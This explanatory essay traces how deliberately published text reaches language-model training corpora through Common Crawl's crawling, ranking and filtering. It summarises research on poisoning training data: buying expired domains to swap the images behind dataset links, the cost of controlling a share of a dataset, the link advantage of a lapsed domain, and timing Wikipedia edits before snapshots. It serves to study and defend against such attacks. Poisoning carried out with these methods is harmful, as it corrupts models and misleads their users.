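# How deliberately published text gets into the web crawls that train language models

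## What a training corpus is and who writes for it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from a very large body of text called its pretraining corpus. Much of that text comes from public web pages, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to add to the corpus, and some people now publish with that aim. Seeding means publishing text so that future models will learn from it, and a seeder is a person or organisation that does so. Seeders include essayists, companies, governments, activists and researchers. Their text may never reach a model, because a page must first pass through a series of mostly automatic steps and can drop out at any of them.

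### Pretraining and tokens

*Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Stefan Baack's 2024 study for the Mozilla Foundation, divides the making of a chatbot into two phases. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and in English it averages roughly three-quarters of a word. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable in that position.

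Suppose a page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Training a model on it raises the probability the model gives to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". A page that named Sydney instead would raise the probability of "Sydney" in the same way, because training doesn't check which page is right.

In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers use example answers and human ratings to turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Seeders mostly aim at the first phase, since that is when the model trains on text from the open web.

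Pretraining needs no human labels, because the model learns by predicting the next word and the text already contains it. Models predict better when they have more text to learn from, so developers collect as much as they can. Baack found that they try to maximise quality, size and diversity together, in corpora far too large for anyone to read. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) gives a figure of about 12.5 trillion tokens for one model. A thousand-word essay would be roughly one ten-billionth of that. Few sources other than the web can supply that much text cheaply.

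Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages released about monthly, instead of crawling the web themselves. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on some filtered version of it. More than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made the first ChatGPT, came from the archive. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that the archive is "very, very small" compared with the number of web addresses that exist.

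Developers also reuse one another's datasets. About 70% of the *Motif 3* corpus came from collections that the chipmaker NVIDIA had already released. A page that passes one company's filters can therefore end up in another company's training data without anyone fetching it again.

### The stages between a page and a model

A page has to pass seven stages, in this order:

1. Discovery: a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, obtains the page's address, usually from a link elsewhere or from the site's own list of its pages.
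2. Fetching: the crawler requests the page and stores what the server sends back, unless the site turns it away.
3. Extraction: software strips out menus, code and other page furniture and keeps the main text.
4. Filtering: rules and small trained models discard text in unwanted languages or with signs of poor quality.
5. Duplicate removal: software deletes copies and near-copies, so that one text does not appear thousands of times.
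6. Weighting: developers decide how often text from each source will appear in training, relative to its natural share.
7. Training: the model's weights change in response to the text that remains.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "curation pipeline" for the fixed sequence of steps, from extraction to duplicate removal, that turns raw crawl pages into a corpus.

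A failure at any stage ends the route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, express this as a product of probabilities. They have in mind text that somebody plants on another person's page:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, once placed) × P(not filtered out, once captured)

The result is the inclusion probability, the chance that a text on the web ends up in a given corpus. If one factor is zero, the others don't matter. Graf and colleagues found that one factor is zero for automated web advertising. An advertiser can put words on a huge number of pages, but the main content of the ads does not appear in the plain text that crawling tools extract, so buying more ads does not help.

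Real campaigns have run into the same problem. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Common Crawl had fetched many of the network's pages, but the archived copies that the auditors checked held no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, which a visitor's browser runs but Common Crawl's crawler does not.

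The audit's second case concerns whether archived pages go on to be used in training. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian operation's site, "Reliable Russian News", during 2023. DFRLab then gave the openings of articles from the site to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chatbot fine-tuning, and the model reproduced none of the articles. DFRLab concluded, surely correctly, that archiving does not guarantee training. But the test cannot show that Meta filtered the pages out, because a model can train on a text and still be unable to recite it.

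### Text in the weights and text found by search

A chatbot can draw on a web page through training or through retrieval. If the page was in the training corpus, it affects answers through the model's weights. That effect needs no internet connection and remains after the author deletes the page. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when a user asks a question, and software adds passages from the results to the model's input without changing the weights. The page stops influencing new answers through retrieval if it disappears, the search engine stops returning it, or the chatbot's operator blocks the site.

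The companies that run chatbots use separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect pages for possible use in training and OAI-SearchBot to collect pages for its search features, while ChatGPT-User may visit a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can admit OAI-SearchBot and refuse GPTBot, but if the site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Anthropic also lists a crawler for search alone, Claude-SearchBot. The same page can reach a chatbot through both training and search, at different speeds.

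Reports about chatbots often confuse the two. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described spending 20 minutes writing a false article for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking. In *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier introduced an extract from the story with the line "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website".

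The episode almost certainly had nothing to do with training data, because no developer collects pages, filters them and trains a new model on them within a day. Germain explained that some AI tools search the internet for details they lack, and that the experiment targeted those searches. When Germain added the words "this is not satire" to the article, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. That also fits with search, because editing a page cannot alter the weights of a finished model. When another journalist published a rival ranking, it failed to displace the first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain attributed this mainly to search ranking, since the BBC story and several blog posts had by then repeated the original claim.

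By contrast, near-verbatim recall is evidence that a model learned a text in training. DFRLab gave the same Llama model the first sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. The model had no search tool, so the wording must have come from its weights.

DFRLab considers false text a worse problem in training than in retrieval, because an operator can block a site from retrieval but can fix contaminated weights only with a full and very expensive retraining. The contrast is sound, but the claim about retraining is too strong. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken what a model learned in pretraining, at least for a mild preference between two brands. Graf and colleagues trained small models on planted text and then fine-tuned them on ordinary assistant data. At 709 million weights, under 15% of the planted preference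 remained.

### Who seeds

The easiest seeders to identify are authors who say they write for future models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, holds that much of the value of writing today is "simply to get stuff into LLMs" (large language models), and would pay to have gwern.net in training corpora. The economist Tyler Cowen made the more modest argument, in a January 2025 column carried by HeraldNet, that more and more people put their questions to models, so a writer who persuades the models even slightly gains influence over people. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes partly for "my foothold in the training data". According to *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, a reported essay on these writers in The American Scholar, Gwern compares writing online to voting on what AI will become.

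Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, doubts that adding text to the corpus has much influence. A good essay arguing for atheism, for example, would have little effect on a model that averages over millennia of writing about religion, and may be unnecessary for a model that can reason through the question itself. On sensitive subjects, he expects fine-tuning to override the corpus anyway. This is a serious objection for subjects with a great deal of competing text, such as religion, but it has less force for narrow factual matters covered by only a few pages.

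Companies want chatbots to recommend their products, and tailoring web content for this purpose is called generative engine optimization (GEO). A common form is a blog post in which a firm ranks itself first among its competitors. Germain told Scientific American about a study in which ChatGPT cited such posts in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. Those citations suggest that ChatGPT retrieved the posts when answering, rather than learning them in training. But commercial text also gets into model weights. Given only a company's name, the Llama model that DFRLab tested supplied the phone number and web address from a paid press release. Whoever wrote the release was probably thinking of customers and search engines, so this is not a clear case of seeding.

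The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items, is the best-known state-linked seeder. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly meant to shape what models say. Coverage of it confuses training data with retrieved data, as in the hot-dog case. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, is about "retrieved data".

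Some activists serve false text to crawlers on purpose, for instance through Poison Fountain, a service that supplies plausible text and code with deliberate errors. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, they hope that models which learn from enough bad material will become too unreliable to use. These activists seem to be a minority even among AI's opponents. Zhang and colleagues studied 21 Reddit communities devoted to the dispute over AI and catalogued the actions against AI that members discussed or reported. Data poisoning accounted for 4.6% of these actions, and altering images to protect them from training was much more common.

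Some researchers plant text to see what happens. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition, bixonimania, to show students how training data shapes a model. They described it in two blog posts and two mock research papers, one of which said outright that it was made up. By April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition to users as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Because this happened within a few months at most, retrieval is again a more likely explanation than training, though the published account does not settle it.

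### Poisoning, and what the stages check

Poisoning is seeding meant to make a model behave in ways its developer would not want. Graf and colleagues distinguish two aims. A poisoner may want to reach the model's users by getting it to produce particular claims or recommendations, or may want to change the model itself, making it less useful or willing to give harmful answers. Whether text counts as poisoning depends on its purpose, whether or not it is true. Poison Fountain's output is poisoning and Gwern's essays are not. True statements chosen to make a model favour one supplier could also qualify, but a novel full of invented facts would not.

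Software that processes billions of pages cannot tell why a text was published. The usual stages do not check whether it is true either, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from their tests that curation keeps documents for their format. Graf and colleagues compared honest and planted text in a simulation that left the live web untouched, replacing readers' comments on archived pages with planted ones. The filters passed 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers do not consider significant.

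Blocklists are a partial exception. They exclude whole sites by address, so they can stop a known propaganda outlet, but only after somebody has listed it. Whether anything else gets through depends on the same accidents. If a page needs JavaScript to display a carefully sourced essay, Common Crawl will capture the page without its text, as it did with Glassbridge's articles.

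## How crawlers choose which pages to fetch

Glassbridge's articles missed the archive because of how its sites delivered them. More often, a page is missing because no crawler requested it. Crawlers find far more addresses than they can fetch, so the people who run them must decide which to fetch first. Common Crawl documents those decisions much more fully than the companies that train the leading models do, and most of what outsiders know about crawl policy comes from Common Crawl.

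### Common Crawl's monthly cycle

Each crawl starts from CrawlDB, a database of known web addresses. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. For each address, it records a priority score, the time of the last fetch and whether that fetch succeeded. New addresses come from earlier crawls, from smaller crawls that Common Crawl runs only to find new pages, and from sitemaps, files in which a site lists its own pages.

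Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl depended mainly on lists of web addresses donated by other organisations, including the search engine startup blekko. When the donations dwindled, it needed an automatic way to find good pages. Its engineer began ranking whole domains, such as wikipedia.org, by harmonic centrality, a score of how well other sites link to them, because following every link would have brought in a lot of spam.

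A domain's score affects whether it enters the crawl and how many of its pages are included. The software gives each address its domain's score, then adds or subtracts points according to when Common Crawl last fetched it, which raises new addresses and those not fetched for a long time. It then adjusts the entry threshold until the list reaches the size limit for that crawl. A new page therefore has a good chance of being fetched early if its domain is well linked, but may go unfetched indefinitely if the domain is obscure.

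An address on the list doesn't always yield a page. In his lecture slides *Common Crawl*, the archive's engineer Sebastian Nagel (2023) estimated that a list of four billion addresses yields about three billion pages.

The crawler's request rate also limits how many pages it can fetch from a large site. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler, CCBot, waits a few seconds between requests to the same site to avoid overloading it, and slows down further if the server returns errors. At one request every three seconds, two weeks of crawling would produce about 400,000 pages from one host (a single named server, such as en.wikipedia.org). This is one reason the most prominent domains tend to be underrepresented. In the December 2025 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2025-51, Common Crawl counted only about 274,000 pages from youtube.com and 201,000 from amazon.com.

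Blogging services look better in the same statistics, because each blog usually has its own host name. Dividing pages by hosts gives a rough idea of how much of each blog the crawler took:

| Domain | Pages in the snapshot | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| wikipedia.org | 4,326,288 | 368 | 11,756 |
| blogspot.com | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
| github.io | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11 |
| substack.com | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6 |
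| wixsite.com | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3 |

These are averages over very unequal sites, and they exclude newsletters that use their own domain names. Still, if someone has a hundred essays at a typical Substack address, one snapshot probably won't contain most of them.

The author also can't choose which of a site's pages are archived. Common Crawl's FAQ describes the archived part of a site as "a randomly selected subset", but the engineer told Baack that the crawl takes the highest-ranked addresses. These accounts seem to conflict, though they would be consistent if the crawler chose randomly among addresses with equal scores.

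### Harmonic centrality

Common Crawl defines the harmonic centrality of a site v as

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u), over every site u other than v

where d(v,u) is the number of link steps between the two sites. What matters for crawling is how easily one can arrive at v by following links, so the steps here run towards v. A site that links directly to v adds 1 to its score. A site two steps away adds 1/2, a site three steps away adds 1/3, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

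An example web has five sites: a hub, three small sites (A, B and C) and a new site, N. A, B and C all link to the hub, and no site links to A, B or C.

- If only the hub links to N, the hub adds 1. A, B and C are each two steps from N, so they add 1/2 each. H(N) = 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5.
- If only A and B link to N, they add 1 each. The hub and C have no path to N, so H(N) = 2.

One link from the hub gives N a higher score than two links from isolated sites. Three isolated links would give N a higher score of 3, but only because so few sites link to this hub. If 1,000 sites linked to it, its single link would give N a score of 1 + 1,000/2 = 501, the same as 501 links from isolated sites.

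On the real web, one link from a central site can raise a new site's score far more than links from a thousand newly registered domains. Common Crawl built a graph from its June, July and August 2026 crawls with 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion links between them. If 50 million of those domains can reach a central site within three steps, a link from that site to a new one puts all 50 million within four steps of the new site. This adds at least 50 million × 1/4 = 12.5 million to the new site's score. Registering a thousand domains and linking them all to the new site would add 1,000.

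Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank, the score that Google made famous, roughly because harmonic centrality is harder for spammers to inflate. In PageRank, each site divides its own score among the sites it links to, so links from high-scoring sites raise a site's score. Spammers can exploit this by building many sites that link to one another and to a target. They can add links under harmonic centrality too, but each invented site adds at most 1 to the target's score.

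A central site may link to thousands of others, all of which gain about as much from it, and the threshold for entering the crawl moves with the competition. A site with such a link therefore ranks higher than the millions that have nothing similar, but the link gives it no advantage over the other sites that have one.

Nobody seems to have shown that the ranking picks the best sites. It counts links to images, fonts and code libraries as well as links that a reader might click. Behrendt (2022) started a discussion on the archive's mailing list, *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, in which Nagel felt unable to judge whether these ranks were better or worse than other public rankings. The other rankings publish only their top million sites, too few to guide a crawler that visits tens of millions. Even so, marketers already compare their clients' scores with competitors'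 (Common Crawl, 2026).

### What the crawler requests and stores

Before it fetches pages from a site, CCBot reads robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists the parts that crawlers should not fetch. CCBot obeys the file, including any request to crawl more slowly. It also does not follow links that the site has labeled "nofollow".

Owners can announce a sitemap in robots.txt, which helps the crawler find pages that no other page links to, but a sitemap does little to get an obscure site crawled. In the thread that Behrendt started, Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, explained that the crawler takes a percentage of the addresses in sitemaps, and only for "important" domains. Nagel added that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains at a time when the archive was crawling more than 30 million.

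CCBot stores the HTML that the server sends but doesn't run JavaScript, so it misses text that JavaScript loads, like Glassbridge's. Lindahl explained in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, a thread begun by Nayak (2025), that CCBot never logs in or sends cookies. It can still collect some paywalled articles, because some sites send the whole article and then use JavaScript to cover it. Unless such a site bans the crawler in robots.txt, CCBot receives the article and cannot detect the paywall.

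The archive also cuts off large pages. Since March 2025 it has kept the first 5 MiB of a page (about 5.2 million bytes), up from 1 MiB before. Five MiB of plain English text is more than 800,000 words, so the limit hardly matters for an essay. It can matter for a page with images or large amounts of code embedded in its HTML, because those count toward the limit.

CCBot estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that stay the same, which leaves more room for new pages (Common Crawl, 2026). A finished essay can therefore appear in one snapshot and be missing from the next ten. This matters little to the author, since developers usually combine several snapshots, often going back years. But searching only the latest snapshot is a poor test of whether the archive holds a page.

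Changes to a site also take time to show up in a crawl. After Common Crawl moved many of its own pages in 2023, its crawler took a couple of months to work through the redirects, according to Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025).

### How small a part of the web this is

The October 2026 snapshot contains 2.16 billion pages. Over the preceding year, monthly snapshots ranged from 1.97 billion pages in March 2026 to 2.61 billion in October 2025. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that CCBot collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August. That is an average of 65 pages per domain. About 0.7 billion of the addresses, a third of the total, were new to the archive.

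A snapshot of that size is less than a tenth of the 25 billion addresses that CrawlDB held in 2023, and CrawlDB leaves out many addresses that Common Crawl finds. Henry Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, told Behrendt that nobody can say what percentage of the whole web this is, because servers create many pages only when someone requests them, according to the visitor, the date or the wording of the request. A calendar, for example, can generate a page for every future day, without end. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, made the same point in another thread, *CC as % of the web?* (2025), and called the web "fractally infinite".

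The limit on size is partly a choice. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach further into low-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Crawlers can also get stuck in "traps", networks of spam pages that link endlessly to one another. Staff intervene by hand only when this happens.

A Common Crawl snapshot favors well-linked domains, so it is not a random sample of the web. CCBot crawls from the United States, so a site with versions in several languages may send it the English one. English makes up about 41% of a recent crawl, according to *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026).

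### The urn model

No one can measure how much of the whole web a crawler covers, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) estimates how much of its own pool of candidates Common Crawl captures in each crawl. All three authors work at Common Crawl. The method resembles how ecologists count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

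In place of the lake there is an urn containing all the domains that the crawler might visit. Each crawl draws a fraction c of them, the coverage. Between crawls a fraction α of the domains survive, and new ones replace the rest. If every domain behaves alike, the share of one crawl's domains that reappear in a crawl k rounds later is

g(k) = c × α^k

because a domain must survive k rounds and then come up in the draw. Plotting g against k gives both unknowns, since the speed of the decline depends on α and the height of the curve depends on c.

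The researchers made a second, independent estimate of c and α from how the number of distinct domains grows as crawls accumulate. The two estimates should agree if domains behave alike, but they did not for the 51 crawls made between 2020 and 2025. The estimate from reappearing domains gave higher survival and coverage than the one from newly discovered domains.

A model with two kinds of domain removed most of the conflict. Some domains form a persistent core, which never disappears and which the crawler captures every time. The others form a changing shell, with its own coverage c_s and survival α_s. If κ is the share of domains in the core, then

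g(k) = κ + (1 − κ) × c_s × α_s^k

As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the curve levels off at κ. κ is about 0.4 in both estimates. Paris and colleagues give a coverage of about 0.78 per crawl.

The core is 40% of the domains in Common Crawl's pool, but far less than 40% of the web, because Common Crawl's ranking has already narrowed the pool. The two estimates still disagree about coverage in the shell. The researchers attribute this to differences among the shell domains, as one would expect when the crawler favours high-ranking sites.

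#### The chance of at least one capture

If a crawl captures something with probability c, it misses it with probability 1 − c. If each crawl is an independent draw, the chance that all of t crawls miss it is (1 − c)^t, so

P(captured at least once in t crawls) = 1 − (1 − c)^t

With c = 0.78, the chance of catching a domain at least once in three crawls is 1 − 0.22³, or about 99%.

That figure says little about a given page, because a domain counts as captured when the crawler takes any page from it. Suppose that a site has 1,000 pages and that the crawler, on the occasions when it visits, takes 65 of them at random, the August average. One particular page then has a chance of 0.78 × 65/1,000, or about 0.05, in each crawl. The table gives the results for that value and for two others, all of them assumptions when applied to a page:

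| Assumed c | After 1 crawl | After 3 crawls | After 12 crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 49% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 11% |

Real crawls are not independent of each other, but the formula assumes they are when it gives even a page with poor odds a fairly good chance of being captured over a year online. Suppose the crawler always captures half of a group of pages and never captures the other half. The average c is 0.5, so the formula gives 87.5% captured after three crawls, but the actual share stays at 50% however many crawls there are. Pages on a domain that stays below the threshold are in the half that is never captured. However, Common Crawl prefers addresses it has not yet fetched, which should raise the odds for pages on domains that do get in.

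Pages can also disappear before a crawler captures them. If each crawl captures an online page with probability c, and the page survives from one crawl to the next with probability α, its chance of ever being captured is c/(1 − α(1 − c)), counting from the first crawl at which it is online. With c = 0.05 and α = 0.95, the chance is 51%, even if crawling continues indefinitely.

Paris and colleagues measured single addresses only in a different archive, the German Academic Web, which was crawled twice a year from 2013 to 2019, starting from about 150 German university and research homepages. The persistent core there was only about 6% of addresses. Outside it, coverage was about 0.51 and survival about 0.62 per round. The different crawling method and the longer gaps between crawls must explain part of the contrast with Common Crawl's 40%, but one would also expect a smaller core of addresses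 if domains last much longer than the pages on them.

### Sites that refuse AI crawlers

These odds all apply only if the site lets the crawler in. By the time of Baack's study, Facebook and The New York Times already used robots.txt to block CCBot from most or all of their pages. About 492,000 sites now mention CCBot in that file, and roughly 95% of those block it, according to *Common Crawl published an AI visibility audit*, the marketing agency Relevant Audience's summary of a guide by Common Crawl. Those roughly 467,000 sites are a small share of the 33.1 million domains in the August snapshot, but they are concentrated among sites with a lot of professional writing. The agency cites a BuzzStream measurement in which 75% of top US and UK publishers blocked crawlers that collect AI training data.

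Blocking by services such as Cloudflare is now a bigger obstacle for a new site than robots.txt. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites to speed them up and protect them, has blocked AI crawlers by default on new domains since 1 July 2025. It also manages robots.txt for a reported 3.8 million other domains. A firewall rule can block CCBot even when robots.txt allows it, according to a Search Engine Journal article on AI crawlers. An essayist who sets up a site on Cloudflare to reach future models may therefore be blocking the crawlers without knowing it.

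Blocking mostly affects later crawls, since Common Crawl's older snapshots remain available and developers still use them. Some publishers have also sent Common Crawl legal demands to opt out, and it has published a list of them since September 2025.

Publishers' refusals to be crawled probably help seeders a little. A newspaper has reasons to keep its articles out of training data, while a seeder wants to be crawled. If many careful publishers block crawlers and seeders don't, seeded text becomes a larger share of the text that crawlers collect. No one appears to have measured this effect, and later filtering could undo it.

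### What leading developers collect for themselves

Any developer can use Common Crawl's archive, but the large AI companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI has GPTBot, Anthropic has ClaudeBot, which collects pages that may go into training, and Meta has Meta-ExternalAgent, which it uses for training and for other products. Google uses its ordinary crawlers instead, and site owners can use a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended to keep their pages out of Gemini training without leaving Google's search results.

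The companies publish this information so that site owners can recognise a crawler and refuse it. They do not publish the web addresses they hold, the number of pages they fetch from each site or the ranking that decides which pages they fetch first. Some of the rules are evidently similar to Common Crawl's. Adobe's *Make your AEM content visible to AI*, a guide for users of its web publishing software, warns that GPTBot and ClaudeBot, like Common Crawl's crawler, miss text that appears only after JavaScript runs. It is not known whether either company uses anything like harmonic centrality.

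Disclosure about finished models has been no better. At the time of Baack's survey, OpenAI had released no information about GPT-4's training data, and Meta had released none about Llama 2's. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on, although the deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 is August 2027. In the European Commission's template for the summary, companies give the names of their crawlers, the period in which the crawlers collected data, and the domains that supplied the most text, which for a large company means the top 10% of the domains it scraped.

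Such a list can confirm that a company collected text from a major newspaper or a large blogging service, but it is much less useful for tracing a seeder. A company that had scraped as many domains as Common Crawl did in August would name about 3.3 million and leave out nearly 30 million, probably including most personal sites. The list also doesn't identify individual pages, and it covers what the company collected, so it cannot show that a page survived filtering.

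Common Crawl is therefore a proxy for what the leading developers collect, and nobody outside those companies can tell how closely the two match. A site can block CCBot and admit GPTBot, or the reverse. A company with more money can crawl a site more deeply and more often, and can license text that crawlers aren't allowed to take. A page that CCBot never fetched may still have reached a developer through its own crawler, so Burns, who works for Common Crawl, overstates the case in telling marketers, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." Baack's survey, the best evidence for the archive's importance, stops in October 2023.

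Anyone can look up an address in Common Crawl's index and see when CCBot captured it, but for AI companies' crawlers, a site owner has only the server's log of visits. A genuine visit from GPTBot shows that OpenAI requested the page, but the owner can't tell from the log whether OpenAI kept it.

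## Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Someone who publishes a new page can't be sure that a crawler will ever fetch it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to avoid this uncertainty by changing material that a dataset already lists or is certain to copy soon. One is to buy web domains that their owners have let lapse, and the other is to edit Wikipedia just before the site takes its regular snapshot. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter training data and then studied the damage. Carlini and colleagues examined whether an attacker could actually do so. They measured how well each method would work, but did not poison any data themselves.

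### Datasets published as lists of links

Publishers release many image datasets as lists that pair each image's web address with a caption, and anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-5B lists five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes and be hard to distribute. Copyright and privacy also discourage publishers from handing out copies.

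The list stays the same after publication, but whoever controls each site decides what a downloader receives. Registrars lease domain names for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the lease. Suppose a photographer's site had 500 pictures on a dataset's list, and the domain lapsed two years later. A new owner could put a different file at each address. Everyone who downloaded the dataset after that would get the new files with the old captions, and the new owner would not need to know who was downloading it or when. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the downloader see different content at the same address.

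To measure how much of the data was exposed, they looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how much of each dataset a buyer could control for $1,000. The table gives their figures for five of the datasets. The last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
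|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. COYO-700M was highly exposed for a new dataset. Collecting it took nearly a year, so some domains had lapsed by the day of its release, when $1,000 would have bought domains hosting about 0.1% of its images.

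At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). An attack can work with far fewer. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M, in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) for each picture they targeted. They got the model to give the targeted picture a chosen wrong label in 60% of cases, and got a safety filter to reject a harmless picture in about 90%. Each test had only ten targets, so these rates are rough. The 1,000 images also had to have suitable captions already, because a domain's new owner can't change the captions, and the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 to get such images.

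An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged where the requests came from. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The real number was probably higher, because this test would miss downloads split across several machines.

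They also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, the only real match belonged to a domain speculator whose server returned an advertisement in place of every image. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. The attack therefore can't have been common by August 2022, but LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, so a sample of that size could have missed a small, careful operation.

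### Checking that a file has not changed

A simple remedy is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash to each entry. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code. The downloader's software recomputes the hash and discards any file whose hash does not match.

After Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes: CC-3M, its larger successor CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

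The hash check also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the remaining images, nearly all presumably harmless. According to the researchers, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. Three more large datasets came out after the paper first appeared, and none had hashes.

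Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in any known protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Even when a dataset came with hashes to check against, few people used them. FaceScrub included hashes, but only one of its six most popular download scripts checked them.

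### What a bought domain offers a text seeder

Text takes up far less space than images, so publishers of text corpora can usually distribute the text itself. *FineWiki* (Penedo, 2025) fits the cleaned text of Wikipedia in 325 languages into 185 gigabytes. Common Crawl also stores the pages it fetches. Someone who buys a domain that Common Crawl archived in 2022 can therefore affect later crawls, but can't change the old owner's text in the 2022 snapshot or in any corpus already built from it.

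An expired domain may still benefit from links that other sites made to its previous owner. Common Crawl sets crawl priority by harmonic centrality, which doesn't depend on who owns a site, so an expired domain that kept even one link from a very central site could start far ahead of a new domain.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this advantage is or how long it lasts. It should shrink over time, because Common Crawl recalculates its link graph from recent crawls and careful site owners remove links that no longer work. The server logs from the image study are weak, indirect evidence that crawlers keep visiting expired domains. The bought domains received about 15 million requests a month. For CC-3M, image requests came from about 2,400 IP addresses each month, and only 64 of those addresses had request patterns that looked like a dataset download. Some of the others were probably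 crawlers, but Carlini and colleagues did not identify them, and a request for an image is weak evidence that a crawler would archive a new article.

Search engines have had this problem for longer. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a rule against "expired domain abuse", which means buying a lapsed domain mainly to raise the search ranking of worthless content. Google's example is a casino site on a domain that used to belong to a medical site. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results, and owners can ask for another review if Google's staff penalised their site. Google allows people to use an old domain for an original site that serves its readers.

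The rule covers Google Search, so it does not apply to Common Crawl or the companies that train models. It matters more for retrieval, because a chatbot that relies on Google's results is less likely to find a site that Google has demoted, even if the site's pages are in a Common Crawl snapshot.

### How a snapshot keeps an edit that editors have removed

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, which is in "nearly every open training corpus" according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*. But volunteers look for bad edits and revert them, or restore the earlier text. Carlini and colleagues studied edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that half of all reversions came within about five minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will usually be gone before anyone copies the page.

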